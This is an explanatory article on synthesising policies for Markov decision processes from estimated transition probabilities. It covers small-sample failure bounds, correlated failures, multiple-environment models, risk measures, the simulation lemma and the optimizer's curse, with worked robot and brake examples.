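# Robust policy synthesis from estimated transition probabilities, and why optimising on sampled averages can mislead

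## What does it mean to synthesise a policy from sampled averages?

A Markov decision process (MDP) models a sequence of decisions whose outcomes depend partly on chance. It consists of states, actions, a probability distribution over next states for each state and action, and rewards or goals. A policy assigns an action to each state. Synthesising a policy means using the model to compute one that maximises either the expected reward or the probability of meeting a specification, a precise statement of what the system must do. Many planners for robots, aircraft and medical treatment work this way.

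Standard methods treat transition probabilities, the chances of moving from one state to another under a given action, as exact. In practice they are usually estimates, the simplest being an average, the share of past trials that led to a particular next state. A planner that optimises on these averages also optimises on their errors.

Four fields face this problem. Operations research, the mathematical study of scheduling, stock-keeping, routing and similar decisions, produced the MDP in the 1950s. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns to act by trial and error, the transition probabilities are unknown at the outset. Formal verification is the branch of computer science that proves whether a system meets its specification. Its models are often too large to build in full, so analysts sample them, and any sampling carries a risk of statistical error, as Suilen, Badings and colleagues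 note in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024). Control engineers start from continuous quantities such as position and speed. They can divide the range of these quantities into finitely many regions, treat each region as a state, and plan on the resulting model. *DARSY* (Badings, Gracia and colleagues, 2026) presents a software tool that does this for systems whose equations nobody has written down. The tool needs only a simulator and a bound on how far a single step can drive two nearby states apart. The fields use different terms (a policy may be called a scheduler, strategy or controller), but the calculation is largely the same.

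### The model and its two kinds of goal

$P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that the system moves to state $s'$ when the decision-maker takes action $a$ in state $s$. The word "Markov" refers to the assumption that this probability depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier history. The state must therefore include everything that matters for what comes next. If a robot's chance of slipping depends on its battery charge, the charge belongs in the state. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) gives as typical states a self-driving vehicle's position, where the action is a direction of travel, and a patient's health, where the action is a choice of medication.

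The value of a policy $\pi$ from a state is what the policy achieves on average when it starts there. The goal defines what counts as achievement, and two goals matter for what follows.

One is expected discounted reward. Each action earns a reward $r(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, shrinks rewards that arrive later:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[\, r(s_0,a_0) + \gamma\, r(s_1,a_1) + \gamma^{2}\, r(s_2,a_2) + \dots \big],$$

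where the run starts in $s_0 = s$ and the policy picks action $a_t$ in state $s_t$.

If every reward lies between 0 and 1, the value cannot exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$. Researchers call this number the effective horizon because it is roughly how many steps ahead still matter. A discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$ gives an effective horizon of 100 steps.

The other goal is to reach a target while avoiding bad states. Nazeri, Badings and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Yet Formal Policy Synthesis for Stochastic Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, define it by a set $G$ of goal states, a set $U$ of unsafe states and a limit of $h$ steps, where $h$ may be infinite. The value of a policy is then the probability

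$$\Pr\nolimits_{\pi}\left(\text{for some } k \le h:\ s_k \in G \text{ and } s_{j} \notin U \text{ for all } j \le k\right).$$

The system must enter $G$ in time without touching $U$ first. What happens after it first enters $G$ does not affect the result. With a reward goal, a large enough gain can offset an occasional crash, but with a reach-avoid goal, any run that touches $U$ before reaching $G$ fails, regardless of what it achieved earlier.

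Wind or wheel slip can push even a well-steered robot into an obstacle, so success usually can't be guaranteed. Badings and colleagues therefore describe formal policy synthesis as the search for a policy with a high probability of success and guaranteed bounds on that probability. Their specifications can also have stages, such as visiting several places in order. The policy must then track progress through the task, so the tool pairs each state of the system with a state of a small automaton that records this progress.

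### Planning when the probabilities are known

Let $V^{*}(s)$ be the best value that any policy can achieve from $s$. For discounted reward it satisfies the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

$$V^{*}(s) = \max_{a}\left\{ r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^{*}(s') \right\}.$$

The best value now equals the immediate reward of the best action plus the discounted average of the best values afterwards. This reduces a problem about infinitely many future decisions to one equation per state. A reach-avoid goal needs no reward or discount. The value is 1 in goal states and 0 in unsafe states, and everywhere else it is the largest average $\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a) V^{*}(s')$ over the available actions. *On the Construction of Barrier Certificate* (2025) describes how the same technique covers pure safety goals, which require the system to stay inside a safe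 region for the whole period.

Value iteration solves the equation by repeated substitution:

1. Start with a guess for every state, for instance zero. For a reach-avoid goal, put 1 in the goal states and 0 elsewhere.
2. For each state, work out the right-hand side for every action, using the current guesses, and keep the largest result as the new guess.
3. Repeat the sweep until the values hardly change.
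4. In each state, choose the action that gives the largest result. These choices form the policy.

A robot at a stiff door can push gently or hard. A gentle push gets it through with probability 0.8, leaves it where it was with probability 0.15 and topples it with probability 0.05. A hard push gets it through with probability 0.9 and topples it with probability 0.1. After one sweep, the hard push looks better, at 0.9 against 0.8. In the second sweep, a robot still standing at the door can try again, which raises the value of the gentle push to $0.8 + 0.15 \times 0.9 = 0.935$. Further sweeps settle at about 0.941, and the resulting policy is to push gently until the robot gets through or topples.

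Chen and colleagues show that, with discounting, each sweep multiplies the largest remaining error by at most $\gamma$. If $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the first guess is off by 10, about 70 sweeps bring the error below 0.01. This count does not grow with the number of states, though each sweep takes longer. A reach-avoid goal has no discount factor to shrink the error. With a limit of $h$ steps, $h$ sweeps give the exact answer, and the best action may then depend on how many steps remain. With no limit, the values rise gradually towards the answer, and a program that stops when they seem to have settled may stop too early. Suilen and colleagues list several variants of value iteration that deal with this. None of this is a serious obstacle for models of moderate size, and planning is a solved problem when the probabilities are known.

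### From counts to a plug-in policy

Now suppose that the probabilities are unknown and that there are records instead. Each record gives a state, the action taken in it and the state that followed. Write $\#(s,a)$ for the number of recorded trials of action $a$ in state $s$, and $\#(s,a,s')$ for the number of those trials that led to $s'$. The sampled-average estimate, in the form that Schnitzer, Abate and Parker use in *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (2026), is

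$$\hat{P}(s' \mid s,a) = \frac{\#(s,a,s')}{\#(s,a)}.$$

If the robot pushed gently 200 times and went through 160 times, the estimated probability of going through is 0.8. This is also the maximum-likelihood estimate, the value under which the observed records would have been most likely. If nobody tried the action in that state, the formula is undefined because its denominator is zero, and the data contain no information about what would happen.

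The number of samples for each state and action depends on where the data come from. Theorists often assume a generative model, a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action the user picks. The user can then draw the same number $N$ of samples for every state–action pair, for a total of $N$ times the number of pairs. Logs of a working system instead contain many samples of the actions its operators usually took, and few or none of the others.

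The plug-in policy is the policy that is optimal if the estimates are taken as the true probabilities. To compute it, one replaces $P$ with $\hat{P}$ in the Bellman equation and solves as before. Agarwal, Kakade and Yang (2019), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal*, call this the most natural approach to planning from samples. Part of its appeal is that estimation and planning are separate, so any efficient planner can be used for the second stage. *Lyapunov-Based Sample Complexity Analysis for Weakly-Coupled MDPs* (2026) applies the method to systems made up of many small MDPs, estimating a transition matrix for each and passing the combined model to a planner. The planner finds a near-optimal policy, since an exact optimum would take too long to compute. Other reinforcement learning methods, such as Q-learning, estimate values directly from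 the records without first estimating transition probabilities.

Three quantities are easy to confuse once an estimated model is in play:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $V^{*}$ | The best value achievable in the real system |
| $\hat{V}^{\hat{\pi}}$ | The value of the plug-in policy $\hat{\pi}$ according to the estimated model |
| $V^{\hat{\pi}}$ | The value of the plug-in policy in the real system |

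The planner reports $\hat{V}^{\hat{\pi}}$, the policy's value in the estimated model, but the deployed robot achieves the policy's real value, $V^{\hat{\pi}}$. The reported value can exceed $V^{*}$, the highest real value any policy can achieve. For a policy chosen without looking at the data, the two values differ only because of errors in the estimated probabilities. The plug-in policy is harder to evaluate because the planner chose it using the same random sample that is used to evaluate it. Agarwal and colleagues note that, for this reason, its value in the estimated model is not an unbiased estimate of its real value. This effect is related to the optimizer's curse, the tendency of the option with the highest estimated value to be overestimated.

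### Two kinds of uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the system itself, which remains even when all probabilities are known. Epistemic uncertainty is a lack of knowledge about the probabilities, and more data can reduce it.

*Decision-making under uncertainty* (Badings, Simão and colleagues, 2023) uses a car to explain the difference between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. If the car is accelerated twice with the same force, it will not reach exactly the same speed, because of many small effects that nobody can track. This variation is aleatoric uncertainty. Now suppose the engineers know only that the car's mass lies between 950 and 1,050 kg. This uncertainty is epistemic, because the mass is the same on every run and weighing the car more precisely would narrow the range. An MDP learned from data has both kinds of uncertainty, because its transitions are random and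 their probabilities are themselves uncertain.

An MDP with exact probabilities fully expresses aleatoric uncertainty through its distributions over next states, but it does not express epistemic uncertainty. A transition probability of 0.5 looks the same in the model whether it was estimated from two trials or two million. More data make a sampled average more accurate, but the average alone does not measure the uncertainty that remains, as *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (2025) points out.

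Averaging over an unknown transition probability and planning with the result does not work in general. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. A machine earns 1 in each period in which it is running, and at the end of the period it keeps running with probability $X$ or stops for good. $X$ is unknown, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. If $X is redrawn independently in every period, the machine behaves as if the probability were 0.5, and with a discount factor of 0.9 the expected total is $1/(1 - 0.45)$, or about 1.82. If $X$ is drawn once and kept, the expected total is the average of $1/(1 - 0.9X)$ over all values of $X$, or about 2.56. The chance of surviving the first period is one half in both cases, but a fixed $X$ applies to every period, so a machine that is likely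 to survive one period is just as likely to survive the next. An unknown transition probability in a robot or a patient usually resembles the fixed $X$, whereas planning with a single averaged number treats it as if it were redrawn every period.

The border between the two kinds of uncertainty depends on the model. A coin toss is the standard example of pure chance, yet someone who knew the coin's exact physical state could predict the result better than chance, as *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) observes. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) makes the same point about noise in general: a model that tracks more hidden quantities can reveal structure in some of what looked like noise. In an MDP, what counts as chance therefore depends partly on the choice of states. If the robot's state omits the battery charge, for example,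 the charge's effect on slipping looks random.

A more pointed objection concerns the phrase "which more data can reduce". *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) describes a hidden two-valued quantity about which the training data carry no information at any sample size, although one observation taken elsewhere would reveal it exactly. The uncertainty is a lack of knowledge, yet more data of the same sort would not reduce it. The objection is sound and applies directly to planning from records, where a million more trials of one action may reveal nothing about another. "More data" therefore has to mean more data on the states and actions in question.

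Benyamine and colleagues write that a policy can perform severely worse when the probabilities used to compute it are wrong, and they name healthcare and vehicle routing among the applications where this matters. One response is the robust MDP, which replaces the single table of probabilities with a set of plausible tables.

### A robot with two routes

A robot has to cross an industrial plant and can take route A or route B. The log holds 1,000 crossings by route A, of which 30 failed, and 20 by route B, none of which failed. An MDP for this problem needs three states: the entrance, the far side (the goal) and a failed crossing (the unsafe state). The robot makes its only decision at the entrance.

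The sampled failure rate is $30/1000 = 0.03$ for route A and $0/20 = 0$ for route B, so the estimated success probabilities are 0.97 and 1.00. One sweep of value iteration compares these estimates, and the resulting plug-in policy takes route B. Its value in the estimated model is 1, which means certain success.

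## What does a sampled average leave out?

The planner sends the robot along route B because $0/20$ is smaller than $30/1000$. It receives only the values of these two fractions, although the log also recorded the number of crossings on each route, their dates, the condition of the floor and the order of the failures. The log itself leaves out any failure too rare to have occurred in 20 crossings. Collecting more data reduces the effect of only some of these omissions.

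### Sample size

No failures in 20 crossings and no failures in 20,000 both give an estimated failure rate of 0, but the second is much stronger evidence that the true rate is low. If the true rate were 5%, the probability of seeing no failures in 20 crossings would be $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%. For 20,000 crossings, it would be below $10^{-445}$.

An average over $n$ independent trials typically differs from the true probability $p$ by about $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, the standard error. For route A this is about half a percentage point. If route B also had a true failure rate of 3%, the standard error over 20 crossings would be 3.8 percentage points, which is more than the rate itself. The estimate could never equal 3%, because 20 trials yield only multiples of 5%. The log would contain no failures with probability $0.97^{20}$, or about 54%, so route B would look perfectly safe more often than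 not, even though it was no safer than route A.

Analysts usually calculate the standard error by substituting the estimate for the unknown $p$. With no failures, the formula gives $\sqrt{0 \times 1/20} = 0$, as if the estimate were exact. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) point out in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* that the standard formula for confidence bounds breaks down in this situation.

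### Events that have not happened yet

If a state never followed a given action in the log, its estimated probability after that action is zero, and the planner treats that outcome as impossible. Repeating the action in the estimated model doesn't reveal the mistake. If the log contains no failed crossing by route B, even a thousand crossings in a row are certain to succeed in the model.

A short calculation shows how much risk a clean record leaves open. If each crossing fails independently with probability $p$, then $n$ crossings all succeed with probability $(1-p)^n$. This falls as $p$ rises, and it reaches 5% when

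$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ above which a clean record would have had a probability below 5%. For route B, it is $1 - 0.05^{1/20}$, or 13.9%. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive the same formula for other confidence levels and warn against judging a treatment harmless because a small trial produced no adverse events.

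Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly $-3$, the bound is close to $3/n$ when $n$ is large. Statisticians call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons who had not yet had a disastrous complication in a series of more than 30 patients.

| Trials without failure | Sampled average | Exact 95% upper bound | Rule of three |
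|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 167 | 0 | 1.78% | 1.80% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.299% | 0.3% |
| 20,000 | 0 | 0.015% | 0.015% |

The bound is the largest probability that the data fail to rule out, so it is a poor substitute for an estimate. Winkler and colleagues use the example of a new contrast agent for X-ray imaging that caused no serious reactions in 167 patients, when the old agent caused one in about 0.15% of patients. The sampled average puts the new agent's risk at zero, while the rule of three allows a risk of up to 1.8%, twelve times that of the old agent. Neither number is much use for choosing between the agents. Winkler and colleagues instead start from a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what one believed before seeing the data. Their prior has a mean of 0.15%, the old agent's risk, and gives a 95% chance that the new agent's risk is below 0.75%. After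 167 patients without a serious reaction, the expected risk falls to 0.022%.

When a record is short, the estimated failure rate depends heavily on the prior. Winkler and colleagues show that priors which statisticians regard as neutral disagree sharply when there are no failures. Route B had none in twenty crossings. A uniform prior, which treats every failure rate as equally likely, gives route B an expected failure rate of $1/22$, or 4.5%, while the Jeffreys prior, another standard option, gives $0.5/21$, or 2.4%. Route A stays at about 3% under both, so it looks safer than route B under the uniform prior but not under the Jeffreys prior.

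Using the upper bound as a cautious input can also backfire. Smith's newborn daughter was the first to test positive in an experimental screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The disorder affects one child in 250,000. The sampled average false-positive rate was zero, which would make the disorder certain after a positive result. With the rule-of-three upper bound, the probability of disease is below 2%, and with the authors' prior it is 5.3%. The upper bound gives the lowest of the three probabilities, so a doctor worried about missing the disease would not consider it cautious.

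Combining several such bounds also compounds their pessimism, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* notes. Suppose a journey has ten different segments and the robot has crossed each of them 20 times without failure. Assuming a 13.9% failure probability for every segment gives a success probability of $0.861^{10}$, or 22%, for the journey. But if the whole journey succeeds with probability $q$, the probability that all 200 crossings are clean is $q^{20}$, which equals 5% at $q = 0.861$. The same log therefore gives a lower bound of 86% for the journey.

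### Conditions that several steps share

The rule of three assumes independent trials with a common failure rate, but real trials often share a day, a patient or the weather. Suppose a brake fails in 10% of uses on the one day in ten when the air is very humid, and never on other days. Over many days, the sampled average settles at 1%. That is the correct failure probability for a single use on a randomly chosen day, but relying on it for several uses on the same day can be badly wrong.

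Suppose a robot has two backup brakes of this kind, which fail independently once the weather is fixed. On a humid day, both fail with probability $0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.01$. One day in ten is humid, so over all days they fail together with probability 0.001. A model that gives each brake a 1% failure rate and multiplies the two rates yields $0.01 \times 0.01 = 0.0001$, which is ten times too low. With a third brake, the estimate is a hundred times too low, because each extra brake divides the modelled risk by 100 but the real risk by only 10.

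For a single brake used 50 times in one day, the error runs the other way. The averaged model gives a survival probability of $0.99^{50}$, or 60.5%. In reality the brake is certain to survive on nine days in ten and almost certain to fail on the tenth:

$$0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.9^{50} \approx 0.90.$$

Both errors arise because the failure rate varies from day to day. If $X$ is the day's failure rate, two brakes fail together with probability $\mathbb{E}[X^2]$, which equals $(\mathbb{E}[X])^2 + \operatorname{Var}(X)$, here $0.0001 + 0.0009$. The averaged model leaves out the variance. A shared condition makes failures cluster, so joint failures and long runs without failure are both more common than the averaged model predicts. The model therefore overestimates the safety of a system that needs only one of several parts to work and underestimates the safety of a system that needs every step to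 succeed.

Either error can lead to a bad decision. Suppose the designers could replace the two backup brakes with a single device that fails with probability 0.0005. The two brakes look five times safer than the device on the averaged model, so designers relying on it would keep them, even though they are actually twice as likely to fail. For the 50-use task, a planner relying on the averaged model would replace the original brake with one that has an 80% chance of surviving, which lowers the chance of survival by ten percentage points.

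More data of the same kind do not help, since the average is already correct at 1%. A record of which trials belong together does help. Without it, even the upper bound fails. For example, 20,000 uses on one dry day produce no failures and a bound of 0.015%, but the true average is 67 times higher. The number of days in such a log matters more than the number of uses.

A shared condition can also link different transitions. Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2023), in *Learning Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Markov Decision Processes*, remark that wind may push a drone left or right into an obstacle but is unlikely to do both. Suppose the wind shifts the drone 10 cm per step, always to the left on half of all days and always to the right on the other half. After 50 steps the drone is 5 metres off course. In the averaged model, the direction of each push is independent of the others,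 so most of the pushes cancel and the typical drift is about 70 cm. A planner using that model would route the drone too close to obstacles.

### Planning for several possible environments

One way to keep this information is to model each environment separately. A multiple-environment MDP is a finite set of MDPs with the same states and actions but different transition probabilities. One of them is the true environment for the whole run, and the decision-maker does not know which. Raskin and Sankur (2014), in *Multiple-environment Markov decision processes*, look for a single policy with guaranteed performance in every environment. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024), in *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, allow for a continuous range of environments, such as all wind strengths a drone might meet. They treat each day's flights as a sample from one environment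 and learn a separate model from each day's transition counts.

Operations researchers have studied the same structure with a different goal. Steimle, Kaufman and Denton (2021), in *Multi-model Markov decision processes*, attach a weight $\lambda_m$ to each model $m$ and look for the policy with the best weighted value,

$$\max_{\pi} \sum_m \lambda_m V_m^{\pi},$$

where $V_m^{\pi}$ is the value of policy $\pi$ in model $m$. Their motivating case was the prevention of heart attacks and strokes, where established risk calculators give conflicting estimates for the same patient. A simpler alternative is the mean value problem, which averages the probabilities first and solves one ordinary MDP:

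$$\bar{P}(s' \mid s,a) = \sum_m \lambda_m P_m(s' \mid s,a).$$

Anyone who pools logs from different days and computes sampled averages is solving a mean value problem, usually without intending to. The weight on each kind of day is the share of trials that happened to come from it.

Steimle (2019), in *Stochastic Dynamic Optimization Under Ambiguity*, measured how much optimising on an average of candidate models adds to the cost of maintaining a machine with six quality levels. At each of six decision times, the operator could do nothing or choose one of two repairs. Steimle drew ten candidate models at random around a common mean, then compared the cost of the best policy for the averaged model with that of the policy with the best weighted value across the ten models. This was repeated for 20 such sets of models. When the models differed widely, so that a transition probability with a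 mean of 0.6 had a standard deviation of about 0.4 between models, the weighted-value policy cut costs by 3.69% on average and by 7.46% at most. When that standard deviation was about 0.15, it saved 0.03%. Knowing the true model in advance would have saved 19.55% in the first case and 4.56% in the second. Steimle, Ahluwalia and colleagues (2021), in *Decomposition Methods for Solving Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Models*, found the same pattern on further versions of the maintenance problem, but they caution that it may not hold for every MDP.

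These losses are small, but the experiment was a weak test of conditions that affect many states at once, such as humid air or a frail patient. Steimle drew the probabilities for each state and action independently, so a model with unfavourable probabilities in one state was no more likely to have them in another. The losses also reflect only the choice of policy. A planner can choose the right policy from an averaged model and still report a survival probability of 60.5% when the truth is 90%.

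Keeping the models apart makes planning harder. In an ordinary MDP the current state is enough to choose the best action, but here the past also gives clues about the environment. After one brake failure the operator knows that the day is humid and that the next use will fail with probability 10%, whereas in the averaged model that probability is still 1%. Badings and colleagues describe how to model this by adding the environment to the state as a hidden component, which yields a partially observable MDP, where the decision-maker sees only part of the state. Steimle proves that the best policy may depend on the whole history, and Rickard and colleagues report that with several environments it may need unlimited memory. Schnitzer and colleagues note that finding the policy without memory that has the best worst-case performance is still NP-hard, even for two fully known environments, which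 means that no known method solves every case efficiently.

### States that group unlike situations

A model can also lose information when its designer chooses the states. Suppose a robot drives through a ten-metre corridor at exactly one metre per step, and the model represents the whole corridor as one state. Each passage adds ten records to the log, nine in which the robot stays in the corridor and one in which it leaves. The model therefore treats leaving as random, with a probability of 0.1 at every step. It correctly predicts that a passage takes ten steps on average, but it puts the chance of leaving within ten steps at $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or 65%, when the robot always does so. It also gives a 41% chance of leaving within five steps, which is impossible at the robot's speed.

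Grouping has broken the Markov property, because the chance of leaving depends on how long the robot has been in the corridor, which the state does not record. The system is deterministic, and no amount of data would correct the estimate. Petrik (2023), in *Safe RL*, lists a violated Markov assumption among the sources of model uncertainty, alongside limited data and missing observations. A simple check is to split the records for a state by what came before. If the next-step frequencies differ by more than chance would explain, the state is too coarse. In the corridor, the robot never exits in the first nine steps and always exits in the tenth.

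A grouped state has a further defect: its transition probabilities depend on who collected the data. Suppose the state "on the factory floor" covers dry patches, where the robot slips in 1% of steps, and wet patches, where it slips in 20%. The operators who produced the log avoided water and spent 95% of their steps on dry floor. The sampled average is then

$$0.95 \times 0.01 + 0.05 \times 0.20 = 0.0195.$$

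A new policy takes a shortcut, with half of its steps on wet floor. Its slip rate is 10.5%, more than five times the estimate. The estimate was correct for the operators' driving, but the planner applied it to a policy that takes a different route.

Using finer states reduces the error from averaging over different conditions, but it leaves fewer trials for each state. If an analyst divides 1,000 trials without a failure evenly among 100 states, each state has ten, and the upper bound on its failure rate rises from 0.3% to 26%. Designers therefore have to weigh this sampling uncertainty, which more data can reduce, against the averaging error, which remains however much data they collect.

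Drift over time has much the same effect as a coarse state, with the date as the missing variable. Schnitzer and colleagues mention that real-world dynamics may evolve. On route A, 30 failures in 1,000 crossings average 3% regardless of when they occurred. If they were spread evenly, 3% is a reasonable forecast. If all 30 fell within the last 100 crossings, perhaps because a floor plate had come loose, the current rate is nearer 30%. An analyst can discard the older records, but an estimate from the remaining 100 has a standard error of 4.6 percentage points. Collecting more data helps only if the new records arrive faster than the system changes.

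### The spread of outcomes

Even if every transition probability is exact, nothing is hidden and the states are fine enough, the planner still reduces each policy to its expected reward, which is also an average, taken over possible outcomes. Petrik gives the example of pest control on a farm. Three policies each earn 1,000 dollars a season on average, but their profits vary by very different amounts. A planner that maximises expected reward ranks all three equally, even though a failed crop can be catastrophic.

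For example, a steady policy might earn 1,000 dollars every season, while a risky one might earn 2,000 dollars in 98% of seasons and lose 48,000 dollars in the other 2%. Both average 1,000 dollars a season.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is a measure that separates them. At level $\alpha$ it is the average outcome in the worst share $\alpha$ of cases. For the risky policy at 5%, the worst 5% of seasons consists of the 2% with the large loss and another 3% that earn 2,000 dollars, so the CVaR is

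$$\frac{0.02 \times (-48{,}000) + 0.03 \times 2{,}000}{0.05} = -18{,}000 \text{ dollars}.$$

For the steady policy it is 1,000 dollars. The general definition for a random reward $X$ is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}[X] = \sup_{z}\left( z - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(z - X)_{+}\big] \right),$$

where $(\cdot)_{+}$ replaces negative numbers by zero and $\sup_z$ takes the largest value over all thresholds $z$.

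A related measure, value at risk, is the highest reward level that a policy reaches or exceeds with probability at least $1-\alpha$. At 5% it is 2,000 dollars for the risky policy and 1,000 for the steady one, so it ranks the risky policy higher. Petrik warns that value at risk ignores how bad the worst cases are. He also warns against computing CVaR as the average of all outcomes at or below the value at risk, a common shortcut that is wrong when outcomes take only a few separate values. For the risky policy, every season's outcome is at or below the value at risk, so the shortcut averages all of them and returns 1,000 dollars.

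The Bellman equation works because an expectation over a whole run equals an expectation of later expectations. CVaR lacks this property, so applying it afresh at every step optimises a different quantity, which in Petrik's comparison approximates the CVaR of the total reward poorly. One remedy is to add information about risk to the state, which makes the model bigger. This effort is not always worthwhile. A company that farms thousands of independent fields and can absorb the occasional loss has good reason to maximise the expected reward, but a family with one field does not.

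A single run with a reach-avoid goal doesn't have this problem, because it either succeeds or fails and one probability fully describes the outcome. The problem returns when many runs count together, especially if they share a condition. If a hundred robots each use the humidity-sensitive brake once a day, they have one failure a day on average, but ten a day on the humid days, which are the worst tenth. Under a model that gives every brake an independent 1% failure rate, the worst tenth of days would average about three failures a day.

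## Why does optimisation make estimation errors worse?

Sampled averages contain errors, and a long task magnifies small ones even if the policy was fixed in advance. Choosing the policy with the highest estimated value adds a bias towards overestimation, because a policy is more likely to be chosen when the data happen to make it look better than it is.

### Small errors over many steps

Suppose a robot has to work for 1,000 steps and breaks down with probability 0.002 at each one. Its chance of finishing is $0.998^{1000}$, or 14%. If the breakdown probability is estimated as 0.001, the calculated chance of finishing rises to $0.999^{1000}$, or 37%. Even careful sampling can produce an error of 0.001 in the estimated breakdown probability, because that is the standard error of an average over 2,000 trials.

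For a fixed policy $\pi$ and a discounted reward, let $P^{\pi}$ be the matrix of transition probabilities under the policy and $r^{\pi}$ the list of expected rewards, one per state. The value is then

$$V^{\pi} = r^{\pi} + \gamma P^{\pi} r^{\pi} + \gamma^2 (P^{\pi})^2 r^{\pi} + \dots = (I - \gamma P^{\pi})^{-1} r^{\pi},$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The $k$-th power of $P^{\pi}$ gives the probabilities of being in each state after $k$ steps, so an error in one entry of $P^{\pi}$ carries over into all the later terms.

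Mannor, Simester and colleagues (2007) show in *Bias and Variance Approximation in Value Function Estimates* that this formula can give a biased value even when the estimated transition probabilities are unbiased and nothing has been optimised. The value is linear in the rewards, so unbiased reward estimates alone would leave it unbiased, but it is not linear in the transition probabilities. If many teams each estimated the robot's hazard from 2,000 trials of their own, their estimates would average the correct 0.002, but the survival probabilities they calculated would average about 21% instead of 14%. This happens because a hazard estimate that is 0.001 too low raises the answer by 23 percentage points, while one that is 0.001 too high lowers it by only 9.

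The simulation lemma limits how large such errors can get. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002) introduced it to work out how often a learning program must visit a state before its estimates there are good enough. In that version, a model's estimate of every policy's value is within $\varepsilon$ of the true value if the model's rewards and transition probabilities are accurate to within a constant times $(\varepsilon / (N T G))^2$, where $N$ is the number of states, $T$ the horizon and $G$ the largest possible return over that horizon. Since sampled averages improve only with the square root of the number of trials, the required number of visits grows with the fourth power of $1/\varepsilon$, so halving the permitted error takes sixteen times the data.

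Kearns and Singh left the constant unspecified. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state the lemma with its constant, for rewards between 0 and 1:

$$\left|\hat{V}^{\pi}(s) - V^{\pi}(s)\right| \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\, \varepsilon_P}{2(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here $\varepsilon_R$ is the largest error in any expected reward, and $\varepsilon_P$ is the largest sum, for any state and action, of the absolute errors in the next-state probabilities. A hazard that is 0.001 too low also makes survival 0.001 too likely, so it adds 0.002 to that sum. The second term contains the effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, twice because the model can put up to $\varepsilon_P/2$ of the probability on wrong states at every step of that horizon, and each wrong state can change the value by up to $1/(1-\gamma)$. Reward errors are multiplied by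 the horizon only once, which is why *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) treats them as less serious.

For long horizons the bound is nearly empty. Let the robot earn 1 for every step until it breaks down, with $\gamma = 0.999$. Its value is 334 in reality and 500 in the model, so the error is about 167. The largest conceivable value is 1,000, and the lemma permits an error of 999. Lobel and Parr trace the slack to the standard proof, which lets the model misplace a fresh share of probability at every step until it has misplaced more than all of it. They calculate instead how far the real and the modelled distributions must still overlap after $t$ steps, which is at least $(1-\varepsilon_P/2)^t$, and obtain

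$$\left|\hat{V}^{\pi}(s) - V^{\pi}(s)\right| \;\le\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1-\varepsilon_R}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon_P/2)}.$$

For the robot, the bound is 500. Modelling a machine that never breaks down with a hazard of 0.001 produces an error of exactly this size, so no sharper bound is possible from the same information. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that any improvement has to come from how the model is learned.

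The lemma holds for every policy at once, including the one a planner later picks. But $\varepsilon_P$ is the largest error anywhere in the model, so a single poorly tested action can determine it, and a planner searching for high values is quite likely to find that action.

### Choosing the highest estimate

Suppose there are $k$ options with estimated values $X_1, \dots, X_k$. The largest estimate is at least as large as any particular one, in every dataset, so its average is at least as large too:

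$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_i X_i\right] \;\ge\; \max_i\, \mathbb{E}[X_i].$$

If every estimate is unbiased, the right-hand side is the true value of the best option. The highest estimate is therefore at least that high on average, and the option with that estimate may be worth less than the best one. The two sides are equal only if the same option has the highest estimate, possibly in a tie, in practically every dataset.

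Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) gave the effect its name in decision analysis. Their example has three options, each with a true value of zero and an independent, normally distributed estimate with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, but the chosen option is still worth zero, so the expected disappointment is 0.85. It would be 0.56 with two such options and 1.54 with ten.

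When the options differ in value, the disappointment is smaller, though less so than Smith and Winkler first reported. A simulation error had affected most of their figures, which they replaced in a correction published in 2007. With true values one standard deviation apart, for instance, the expected disappointment is 0.54, where the original paper had 0.22. The corrected figures for three options are:

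| Gap between neighbouring true values | Expected disappointment | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

When the options' true values differ by one standard deviation of the estimates, the decision-maker usually chooses correctly but should still expect the chosen option's true value to fall short of its estimate by half a standard deviation.

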